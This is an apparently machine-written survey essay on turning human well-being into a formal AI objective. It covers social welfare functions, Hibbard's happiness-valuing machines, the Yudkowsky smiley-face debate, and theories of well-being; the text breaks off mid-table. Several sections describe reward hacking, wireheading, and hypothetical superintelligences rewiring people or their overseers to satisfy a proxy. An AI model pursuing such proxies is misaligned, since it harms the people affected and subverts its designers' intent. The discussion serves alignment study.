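# Turning human well-being into a formal objective for AI systems

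## What a welfare objective is and which choices it requires

A welfare objective is a formal goal for an AI system that scores outcomes by the well-being of the people affected. Well-being, or welfare, means how well a life goes for the person living it. Plans to give machines such a goal go back at least to the early 2000s, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that value human happiness. These plans have returned now that people ask chatbots for advice about their marriages and careers. The current proposals differ a good deal in ambition. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) calls for human flourishing to become a "governing objective function" for AI systems, with success judged by the effects on society as a whole. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that is trained and tested for long-term well-being.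 Both proposals require someone to specify what counts as a better life and how to weigh one person's life against another's.

### Objectives, rewards and goal systems

An objective specifies which outcomes are better than which. Economists usually write it as a ranking, such as A above B and B above C. A utility function puts numbers on the ranking, say 10 for A and 7 for B, so that a machine can compare outcomes and average over uncertain ones. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) notes that every utility function yields a ranking, but some rankings fit no utility function. For example, someone might accept no loss of freedom, however small, for any gain in comfort, which is how people often talk about rights. That person can rank outcomes, but no utility function can reproduce the ranking if freedom and comfort both vary continuously.

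In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and receives a number called a reward. Training shifts the system towards actions that bring more reward over the long run, but these may not serve the designer's purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) recounts how an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to maximise its score by going round in circles forever, without finishing the race.

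A goal system is the part of an AI system that determines which outcomes it acts to bring about. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, distinguish this from reward. A machine whose only aim is a high reward may get it by seizing control of the reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. The advanced machine they describe has a utility function over states of the world, so in theory it gains nothing from a false reading. With a welfare objective of this kind, the machine would work to make people happy rather than to raise their happiness scores.

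Nobody writes a utility function of that sort into today's assistants. Developers usually give them aims through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often alongside written principles. Raters mark which candidate response they prefer, and training makes similar responses more likely. Typically, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices and supplies the reward. This process gives the assistant a set of tendencies but leaves the objective behind them implicit.

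### From data to a decision

A welfare objective makes it explicit. Number the people affected from 1 to n. For each person i there are some data x_i, such as survey answers or health records, and a measure m turns them into a level of well-being w_i. A social welfare function W combines everybody's levels into one score. The system then picks, from the set P of actions that the constraints permit, the action a with the highest expected score:

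w_i = m(x_i)

choose a in P to maximise E[ W(w_1, ..., w_n) | a ]

E stands for the expected value, the average over possible results weighted by their probability. The term w_i is the measured level of a person's well-being, which may differ from their actual well-being.

A hypothetical example shows how much each part of a welfare objective matters. A system draws up the rota for a hospital ward with three nurses. If it leaves one nurse on permanent nights, it predicts life satisfaction of 8, 8 and 3 out of 10. Sharing the nights would put all three nurses at 6 if the change goes smoothly (probability 0.9) and at 4 if it does not. The expected sum for sharing is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 12 = 17.4.

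| What the system maximises | Keep the rota | Share the nights |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the nurses' life satisfaction | **19** | 17.4 |
| Level of the worst-off nurse | 3 | **5.8** |
| Sum of the nurses' mood after a shift | 17 | **17.4** |
| Sum of life satisfaction, with one patient included | 24 | **25.4** |

In the third row, the question is about mood, and the two day nurses are assumed to answer 7 instead of 8. All other ratings stay the same. The fourth row adds a patient whose welfare is 5 if the night nurse is permanently exhausted and 8 if the night nurse is rested. Every row describes the same ward and uses the same arithmetic.

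### Where the choices lie

The first choice is what w means. It could be life satisfaction, pleasant feeling, getting what one wants, or having goods such as friendship or knowledge, and philosophers have argued over these options since antiquity. Positive psychology, the empirical study of happiness, meaning, strengths and other features of lives that go well, bears on this choice. In the account given in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), the field's origin offers a parallel for AI. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on illness and impairment, and their instruments could diagnose a disorder but not describe a good life. Positive psychology added theories and measures for purpose, strengths and well-being. On this view, AI safety research has similarly catalogued harms and still has little to offer on benefits.

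The field supplies candidates for w and evidence about what causes well-being. One research tradition takes flourishing to cover physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. The evidence on causes is needed because a system has to predict how an action will affect w before it can choose. Anderson and colleagues draw on findings of this kind. People get used to improvements, so a conversation that lifts someone's mood tonight may have no effect a month later. Self-focused attention is associated with more depression and anxiety, and concern for others with higher well-being. Much of this evidence is correlational, so it only weakly supports predictions about what an action would change, though some experiments that trained people in kindness did raise their well-being. No amount of such evidence settles which candidate is the right w. Gabriel attributes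 this to the gap between facts and values: people can be mistaken about what is good, so a record of what they do and believe does not establish what is good.

Even after people agree on what to measure, they still have to choose how to measure it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The studies found annual rates from minus 6 per cent, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains are worth nothing. Much of the spread seems to come from differences in how the studies measured the rates. Baum's subject is people's values rather than their welfare, but a system that adds up well-being over years also needs a discount rate, and its designers have to choose a source for it.

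Designers must also choose whose w goes into the list, which Baum calls the question of standing. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and elections leave children out. Future people and animals cannot answer surveys. AI systems, if they ever have a welfare of their own, could be copied until they outnumbered everyone else. Baum argues that designers cannot leave this choice to the machine, because any procedure for deciding who counts has to start with somebody already counting. For example, women in the United States got the vote when men voted to give it to them. He makes this argument about systems that follow society's moral views, then points out that the same question arises for a machine built to maximise welfare.

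Choosing the form of W is a question of political philosophy. A utilitarian function adds up the individual levels, as in the first row of the table. A maximin function, often called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst-off person, as in the second. Assumptions that look harmless can have large effects. Korinek and Balwit show that if each person's utility rises in proportion to their consumption, maximising the utilitarian sum means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it. Developers also make this choice without noticing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that alignment methods tend to combine the values of different people "often implicitly or indirectly". When developers pool many raters into one reward for RLHF, they have already chosen how to weigh one rater against another.

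Political philosophy also supplies the constraints. Suppose the two day nurses have contracts that exempt them from night shifts. Sharing the nights is then excluded from P, and the rota stays as it is regardless of the figures in the table. Rights likewise rule out doing certain things to a person, even for a better total. They are also awkward to implement. Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning, which maximises a quantity over time, has the same structure as utilitarianism, so the engineering favours some moralities over others. The constrained methods he reviewed in 2020 required every constraint to be specified in advance, and they satisfied those constraints only approximately.

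Last, someone has to have the authority to make these decisions. It could be the hospital, the nurses, the software company or a legislature. Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different and reasonable moral beliefs could accept as fairly chosen, rather than to find the true moral theory and install it.

### The user and everyone else

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment, which discussions of AI alignment often blur. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effect on other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it has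 made politics more polarised. Which kind of alignment has failed depends on Mark's reaction, even though the software is the same. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he set was too narrow to capture what he cared about. If he doesn't mind, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

The operator here means whoever creates and controls the system. A chatbot's operator is normally a company, so the user is a third party with separate interests. An assistant that tells a lonely user to log off and ring a friend may help the user but lower the company's engagement figures. Serving the user can also hurt other people. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car. Driving faster benefits the people inside, while driving slower saves energy, which benefits almost everyone else. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile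 varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed.

In the notation above, an assistant devoted to its user has a W with a single entry, w_user, while a socially aligned one has an entry for everyone it affects. Anderson and colleagues propose a middle option that keeps the user's long-term well-being as the target and adds constraints against harm to other people and to the stock of shared facts. This is easier to build than a full W, but it doesn't count benefits to other people.

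Korinek and Balwit formally define a system as socially aligned if its choices fit the rankings of outcomes that people in a society share. These shared rankings need not be complete. People may all prefer A to both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C, and politics has to settle such disagreements. A socially aligned system can also have bad effects on some people. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system that creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may be worth having.

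### Welfarism

Welfarism is the view that well-being is the only thing that matters in itself. If each person fares equally well in two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good, however else they differ. On this view, clean water, works of art and honest courts are valuable only because of what they do for someone's life. Part of its appeal is the thought that nothing would be good or bad in a universe where nobody could feel anything. Critics object that a sadist's pleasure seems to make the world worse even if it is good for the sadist. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if no creature ever sees either.

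The scoring in the scheme above is welfarist, since W depends only on levels of well-being, but the constraints need not be. A designer may forbid lying for the welfarist reason that it tends to make lives worse, or because it wrongs people regardless of its effects, which a welfarist cannot accept as a reason. So someone who isn't a welfarist can still want a welfare objective, simply because they think well-being matters a great deal and AI systems currently neglect it.

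### Why well-being, and why many people hesitate

The case for a welfare objective rests largely on the weaknesses of the alternatives, which Gabriel reviews. A machine that follows a person's instructions literally can produce results the person did not want, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. A machine that understands what people mean will do better, but people sometimes mean to do foolish or cruel things. It could infer preferences from behaviour, but behaviour reflects addiction and spite as well as considered choice. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have known little except misfortune and so reconcile themselves to it. A system that gave them what they want would help to keep them where they are. Correcting for ignorance and faulty reasoning is not enough either, since a well-informed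 and perfectly consistent person can still want to harm themselves or others.

A system that aims at people's interests would not help them harm themselves, and one that considers everyone's interests is less likely to harm others. Gabriel adds that people disagree less about the core of well-being (health, security, relationships, autonomy) than about what it is rational to want. Laukkonen and colleagues draw a comparison with the professions. A doctor, for example, is supposed to promote the patient's health, not just follow the patient's orders, though the patient keeps the final say. RLHF has no built-in aim of promoting the user's good, and users may well prefer flattery to the truth.

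This is a better argument against pure obedience than for maximising welfare, which Gabriel himself does not endorse. A machine would be wrong to frame an innocent man even if doing so calmed a riot and left the city better off overall.

The most serious worry is what a very powerful system would do with a welfare objective. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that can reshape the universe and follows its specification exactly. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills space with tiny digital minds, each repeating the single most pleasant experience for ever. If told to satisfy human desires, it rewires people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, which takes fewer resources than building them a utopia. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. They argue that rules would not prevent such outcomes, because a machine would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle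 to get round, and a rule inside its goals would need an exact definition of "harm", which nobody has.

These are thought experiments, and part of the genie example is now dated. Language models handle ordinary meanings well, so a machine that cannot tell what people mean by "happy" looks less likely than it did in 2012. But a system can understand happiness and still pursue a number that stands in for it, just as the boat in CoastRunners pursued the number that training rewarded. Laukkonen and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of flourishing as an aim, want AI systems to support good lives actively. Yet they warn against treating well-being "as a single objective to maximize", because they think people should decide for themselves how to live. They therefore disagree with *Optimising for Flourishing*, though both want people to flourish.

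## An early proposal: machines that value human happiness

Between 2001 and 2006, Bill Hibbard specified nearly every part of a welfare objective: what well-being is, how a machine should detect it and how to combine it across people. His proposal is specific enough to check, and it started a dispute over whether a very intelligent machine could misunderstand happiness.

### What Hibbard proposed

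In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes. He preferred to design the machine's motives. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into a far more capable machine as its innate values, so that human happiness reinforced its behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and value the happiness it predicted, but it would have no values in its own interest.

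In the notation of the previous section, the data x_i are a person's expressions and the measure m is the trained recogniser. Hibbard gave no formula for W in 2001 but warned against maximising average happiness, because a machine might then learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to the one who needs it.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) changed the machine's target to expressions of long-term life satisfaction and wanted it to give the distant future heavy weight. He drew on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who had argued that people find happiness through a purpose beyond their own pleasure rather than by chasing immediate pleasure. Hibbard also considered a complex formula for well-being but thought that letting people express their own well-being showed more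 respect for their freedom.

Hibbard cited a 2001 review by Richard Ryan and Edward Deci for the psychology. It covers hedonic research, which equates well-being with pleasure and satisfaction, and eudaimonic research, which equates it with meaning and the development of a person's potential. Hibbard held that psychologists on all sides were looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction, but this overlooks their disagreement about what well-being is. On a eudaimonic view, a person can be satisfied with a life that isn't going well, so designing a machine to measure only satisfaction means choosing the hedonic view.

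To combine people's happiness, Hibbard borrowed from John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Hibbard applied this idea, which Rawls had used for wealth and other social goods, to happiness, so the machine would try to raise the happiness of the least happy people. This would also stop it from helping a majority to oppress a minority. The machine would keep counting people after they died, at the lowest possible level of happiness, so that it had no incentive to kill the miserable. Hibbard saw that someone who could never be consoled might absorb all the machine's efforts, but he hoped that a superintelligence could console anyone.

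A year later he softened the rule. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked critics to attack a system that meets six conditions:

1. It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as people change.
2. It counts people after death at the maximally unhappy value.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase or reduce their number.
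4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
5. It models every person and what makes that person happy in the long term.
6. It models how people's interactions affect each person's happiness.

The first condition replaced the hard-wired recogniser of 2001, which Hibbard now rejected. He had described the alternative in 2004, in a passage he quoted to Yudkowsky two days before sending the list. One set of learning processes would recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. A second set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for happiness as the first set defined it.

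### The smiley-face objection

Yudkowsky had objected to the plan since at least 2003, when he wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that simple values grow richer as a mind learns. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later for much more. He argued that an intelligent machine would likewise come to connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work.

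In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that quoted the 2001 plan and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". His argument was about how machines learn from examples, and *Magical Categories* illustrates it with a story that may not be true. Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it does well on their photographs, including ones they had not used in training. It then fails in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect the weather.

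A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting all of them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept of a smile, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A training set rules out the concepts that misclassify its examples. A vast number remain that classify every training photograph correctly but differ on whether a molecular smiley face is a smile. The way the machine generalises determines which of these it adopts.

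Ordinary testing would not reveal the error either. Yudkowsky pointed out in the email exchange that a machine early in its development cannot build molecular smiley faces, so nobody has a chance to correct how it values them. By the time it can build them, the enormous number of artificial smiles would outweigh its makers' frowns.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He thought anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human. Yudkowsky answered that telling the two apart is trivial, because the images differ, and that the important question is whether the machine would classify them as its designers would. Hibbard accepted this wording and replied that people agree almost unanimously that a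 molecular smiley face is not a human being. A sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for classifying things as people do, he argued, will learn that consensus.

### Recognising happiness and aiming at it

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about different questions. One was whether the system can tell real happiness from a fake, and Hibbard's expectation that it can has held up well. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote. The other question, which is harder, was how the system should judge cases on which people have not yet formed a consensus. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged patient on life support. A system trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not learn whether ending her life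 support was murder. Hibbard admitted that people disagree about ambiguous cases, and a powerful machine could create many more of them.

The other question is whether the system's goal refers to happiness itself. As the previous section noted, a system that understands happiness can still pursue a stand-in for it, which here is a smile. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard had a perfect recogniser of human smiles. Even then, he argues, the machine would fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make copies of them. He sees the same problem in the 2004 design, whose first set of processes is rewarded for human agreement, because a machine could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

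Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, asked why the machine wouldn't leave everyone's pleasure centres switched on. The case resembles what philosophers call the experience machine. Hibbard replied that nobody would recognise such people as satisfied with their lives. He said that we look for love, meaningful work, activity and curious conversation, and that the machine would look for the same things. Powell answered that he wouldn't do this to people because he cares about what they say they want, whereas the machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is part of how they express their emotions. This gives their protests some weight, but a machine that can alter people could also change what they say.

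### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, described in the previous section, extends the worry to every known moral theory. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. It gives you fifty years to supply a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If you fail, it adopts the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Philosophers have found cases in which each known theory gives an intolerable answer. These cases are ordinarily just objections in a seminar, but the genie has the power to make them real and lacks the common sense that leads a person to stop.

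The genie can be intelligent without being modest, honest or open to moral argument. Muehlhauser and Helm define the relevant kind of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, whatever the goals are. They suggest that people assume intelligence comes with other good qualities because they admire it.

A more scientific definition of the goal would not help either. One account in neuroscience holds that a sensation becomes pleasant when brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to it. A machine given that definition could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to everything a person senses. Changing people's desires may be easier than satisfying the ones they already have, because those conflict, both within one person and between people.

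The same reasoning applies to Hibbard's goal. If expressed life satisfaction is the target, changing what people express may be easier than improving their lives. Muehlhauser and Helm think the most promising approach starts from what people would want under ideal conditions, rather than what they want now.

### Loosemore's defence

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sides with Hibbard and develops the charge of contradiction. His nanny is a machine told to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. He asks why anyone would call this machine superintelligent when we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed the same thing.

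Loosemore argues that any advanced machine will know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts fit the world imperfectly, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that the drip plan conflicts with their intentions and must come from a design error. Everything the machine knows about itself makes this plausible, so the scenario works only if it replies that it doesn't care. Such a reply assumes what Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which no evidence of faulty reasoning can move the machine once it has reached a conclusion. He thinks no coherent intelligence could follow this doctrine while knowing that it is fallible, and that even a badly designed machine would notice the conflict and redesign itself.

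Loosemore also proposes a safeguard, a separate piece of code that checks plans against what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore replies that a machine that must ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. In the design he prefers, values consist of a great many weak constraints that the system tries to satisfy together, so no single faulty definition can control its behavior. He says that the roughly seven billion living humans are working examples of this design, and that there are no working examples of a generally intelligent machine built on pure logic.

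The design proposal is the strongest part of this defence. Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's picture than to the genie, since engineers do not write the models' values as a single explicit formula. The argument from fallibility is weaker, because it treats an unwanted goal as a mistake in reasoning. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it led to offspring, yet people who understand this still use contraception without making any such mistake. A machine could likewise know what its designers intended and have no goal of doing it. Loosemore's checking code would supply that goal, but its definition of approval would have to be right. Heylighen, who doubts that language models have drives of their own, still regards badly specified criteria as a real problem for AI.

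### Hibbard's repair

Hibbard later accepted much of the objection. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he concedes that his 2001 plan might lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness. His answer has two parts. The first, from *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), defines an agent's utility on its learned model of the world instead of on its observations, to guard against the false readings described in the previous section.

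The second part of the proposal deals with altered people. If an operation made a woman content with anything, she might afterwards rate her life at 1 on Hibbard's scale from 0 to 1. His system instead uses a simulation of her as she is today to explore that future and rate it. The rating might be 0.1, so the operation no longer gets a high score. This changes the objective from the happiness people show to the value they place on a possible life.

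The repair depends on an accurate model of each person, and it is hard to reconcile with Hibbard's wish to keep relearning human values. He wants the relearning so that a machine would not run the world on the prejudices of past centuries. But each update also includes any changes the machine has caused in people's values since the last one, even unintended changes.

### Do the conditions work together?

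Hibbard's rules for combining people's happiness raise a separate problem, which would remain even if the machine measured happiness perfectly. The examples below, which are not his, use a scale from 0 to 10 and count a dead person as 0.

Counting the dead at 0 prevents an unhappy person's death from improving the machine's score. Suppose nine people score 7 and one scores 3, for an average of 6.6. If the unhappy person died and was removed from the list, the average would rise to 7. If that person is instead counted at 0, the average falls to 6.3. But the same rule means that a patient dying in agony at 1 always scores better alive, even if that patient begs to die. Hibbard acknowledged in 2005 that euthanasia was a matter for political debate.

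The rule fails when the machine also follows the 2005 principle and maximises the happiness of the least happy person. After a single death, the lowest level is 0 whatever the machine does, so raising everyone else from 3 to 9 scores the same as leaving them at 3. Hibbard noticed this problem in 2014, and also saw that taking the dead off the list could bring back the incentive to kill the unhappiest person. Breaking ties by comparing the next least happy person would solve the first problem, but he chose a weighted average instead.

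An average brings back the incentive to change the number of people. Suppose eight people are alive at 7 and two are dead:

(8 × 7 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 5.6

Adding a new person at 7 gives:

(9 × 7 + 2 × 0) / 11 ≈ 5.73

The score has gone up although nobody's life has improved. Any newcomer whose happiness is above 5.6 raises it, even one less happy than everyone else alive. Hibbard's second condition causes this because the dead pull the average below the level of the living, although the third condition was meant to prevent it.

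Giving unhappiness extra weight makes the problem worse. One simple way is to average the square roots of people's happiness levels, so that a gain counts for more at the bottom of the scale. The average is then 0.8 × √7, or about 2.12, and adding anyone whose level is above 4.48 raises it.

Over a longer period, the incentive can reverse. When the newcomer dies, the plain average drops to 56/11, or about 5.09. If nothing else changes, each year of the newcomer's life adds about 0.13 to the score, and each year after their death subtracts about 0.51. To break even, the newcomer would have to live four times as long as the machine keeps counting them after death. A machine that gives the distant future as much weight as Hibbard wanted might therefore discourage births.

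Hibbard's 2014 version avoids both incentives by fixing the list of people at the time the machine makes its calculation. It still counts the dead at 0 and gives more credit for raising low scores than high ones, but newcomers are not on the list, so they cannot change the average. Children born later are therefore not counted until someone updates the list. Hibbard suggests that the people already on it decide by consensus whom to add.

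## Choosing an account of well-being

Hibbard measured well-being by the life satisfaction people express, and that choice caused much of his difficulty, though other measures would have caused different problems. Philosophical theories of well-being differ most on the unusual situations that an optimising machine might create.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into hedonism, desire satisfaction views and objective list views. Philosophers often file a fourth view, perfectionism, under objective lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* adds that a theory has to explain both which things make up well-being and what makes them good for the person. An AI system could rely on the first explanation alone in familiar situations, but it needs the second to work out whether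 something new, such as friendship with a chatbot, counts.

### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best argument for this is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. In Jeremy Bentham's version only intensity and duration matter, so a machine would track something like this:

w_i = total over time of (intensity of pleasure − intensity of pain)

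The formula assumes that pleasure is one kind of thing, but eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't obviously share a feeling. A hedonist can define pleasure as any experience a person wants to continue, but that makes hedonism hard to distinguish from a desire theory. Another reply is that pleasures can differ greatly and still be one kind of thing, just as red and blue are both colours.

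Adding up intensity over time also has the odd result that a long enough life of faint pleasure is better than a rich human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only a faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life yields 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's yields 0.01. The human total is 8,000, which the oyster overtakes after 800,000 years. Some hedonists accept this result. John Stuart Mill instead held that some pleasures are of a higher quality, and that people who have tried both kinds can judge which. Critics reply that if a quality such as nobility makes a pleasure better without making it more pleasant, something other than pleasure is adding value.

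This total does not depend on what the pleasure is about, so a literal maximiser of it would behave like the genie that Muehlhauser and Helm imagine, which fills space with tiny contented minds.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick turned this feature of hedonism into an objection in 1974. He imagined a machine that gives you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved in return. Once inside, you don't know that the experiences are artificial. In his 1989 version, you plug in for life, and everyone else has the same option, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If only pleasure matters, you should plug in, but most people say they wouldn't.

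The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that people's preference for living in contact with reality cannot refute hedonism by itself. Most people also value wealth, but it doesn't follow that wealth is good in itself. The better argument is an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about contact with reality because it really is good for them. This argument fails if something else explains the preference better.

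Weijers (2013) found in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality to the machine in Nozick's 1974 scenario. In a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71 per cent preferred reality. But about a third of Weijers's students who refused the machine gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a worry that it might malfunction. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople.

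Another explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. Everyone who answers Nozick's question believes they already live in reality, so plugging in also means giving up the life they know. Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. When De Brigard's scenario made the real life worse than the simulated one, only 3 of 24 students chose reality.

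This is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and a person who values reality may still not value it enough to accept a much worse life. Weijers warns that the gap between 84 per cent and 13 per cent could partly reflect differences between the two groups of students. His own experiments changed one feature at a time. Removing distractions from Nozick's story lowered the share choosing reality by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger, Boris, instead of the student's own life lowered it by another 12. Saying that Boris had already been living partly in the machine and partly in reality, so that neither was the status quo, lowered it by 12 more. Similarly, in an earlier pair of scenarios, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) wanted Boris to connect when neither life was the status quo, compared with 45 of 93 (48 per cent) when one was.

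In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers called status quo bias the best explanation of the usual answer. In his later figures, it accounts for only about 12 of the 40 points. Even that part may not be a bias. According to *Experience machine experiments*, Basil Smith argued that people may reasonably want to keep their existing relationships. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

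The experiments make hedonism look more defensible than its reputation suggests, but they don't support it. Even after all of Weijers's corrections, roughly 44 per cent of students chose reality for Boris, although the machine offered him more enjoyment. A hedonist can answer that caring about real achievements is a useful habit, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. That may be true of people, but the habit would be unnecessary if a machine could deliver the pleasure directly.

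### Desire satisfaction

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This handles the experience machine neatly, at least for most people. A woman who wants to write a novel, and not just to feel as if she had written one, doesn't get what she wants inside it. (The few who do want to plug in would be better off there, which many critics of hedonism find just as hard to accept.) The main attraction of the view is that each person sets the standard for their own life. Economists had a practical reason as well, since they can observe choices much more easily than pleasures. The machine would track:

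w_i = sum of the strengths of all the person's fulfilled desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several versions of desire theory, each of which faces a difficult case. If only present desires count, a furious boy who wants to shoot himself because his mother has banned him from a nightclub is better off pulling the trigger. Counting desires over a whole life avoids that result, but it still has trouble with Parfit's example of a drug that is free, always available and gives no pleasure. Anyone who takes the drug wakes up every morning with a strong desire for more. If each morning's desire has a strength of 5, taking the drug daily for forty years adds 5 × 365 × 40 = 73,000 units of fulfilled desire.

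A literal maximiser of this total could succeed by giving people cravings and promptly satisfying them, without rewiring anyone's brain as Muehlhauser and Helm's genie did. An app that creates a daily urge to open it would score well on this measure.

A desire theorist can give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life. Most people want not to be addicts, so the theory no longer implies that the addictive drug makes them better off. But an orphan raised in a monastery, who could leave to become a cook or a gardener, may choose the worse life by staying because he has no idea what either alternative is like. The obvious fix is to count what he would want if he were fully informed. This runs into a problem with John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The fix implies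 that this is the best life for her, which some philosophers accept.

Another, more general objection goes back to Aristotle. People usually want to write a novel because they think it is worth writing. If they are right, the value comes from the novel or from writing it, and the desire is only a response to that value.

### Objective lists and perfectionism

Objective list theorists accept this and name the valuable things directly: friendship, knowledge, achievement and usually pleasure. The best argument for a list is that it gives plausible answers in cases that are hard for the other theories. It implies, for example, that the grass-counter is missing something even though she is content and has what she wants. Aristotle supplies a test for whether a list is complete. A list of only friendship and pleasure is too short if adding knowledge to a life that has both would make that life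 better.

A machine using an objective-list theory would score each item on the list, such as friendship or knowledge, and add up the weighted scores. If it applied the list literally, it might arrange friendships for a hermit, or make someone learn the telephone directory because facts count as knowledge. Critics call such theories elitist because they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting friendship or knowledge only when the person also wants or enjoys it. This protects the hermit from unwanted company, but a machine that can change tastes could still make him enjoy company.

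Designers can also put autonomy on the list, so that taking over someone's choices lowers the score, or they can leave the list alone and exclude interference from the set P of permitted actions. A theory of well-being defines what is good for a person but leaves open whether anyone may impose it. For example, someone can believe that opera is better for people than television and still oppose forcing them to choose opera.

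Perfectionists try to explain what the items on the list have in common by saying that each one develops or perfects human nature. Aristotle held that reasoning is the characteristic human activity, and that a good human life therefore consists in reasoning well. Perfectionism improves on a bare list by offering a principle for new cases. A designer who wonders whether skill at a video game counts as an achievement can ask which human capacities it exercises.

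On this account, the machine would track how far people have developed their capacities. A literal maximiser might impose very strict training on everyone and take misery into account only where it slowed their development. The standard objection to Aristotle's argument is that being a good example of a human being need not be good for that person. A machine able to redesign people would raise another difficulty, because changing human nature would change the standard the machine was supposed to meet.

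### The psychologists' models

Psychologists have produced their own lists, usually with an accompanying questionnaire. A designer can use any of these lists as w, but doing so means adopting a philosophical view that the psychologist who built the list may not share.

| Model | What it covers | Nearest philosophical family |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective well-being (Ed Diener) | Life satisfaction, frequent positive feelings, few negative feelings | Hedonism for the feelings; a desire theory about whole lives for satisfaction |
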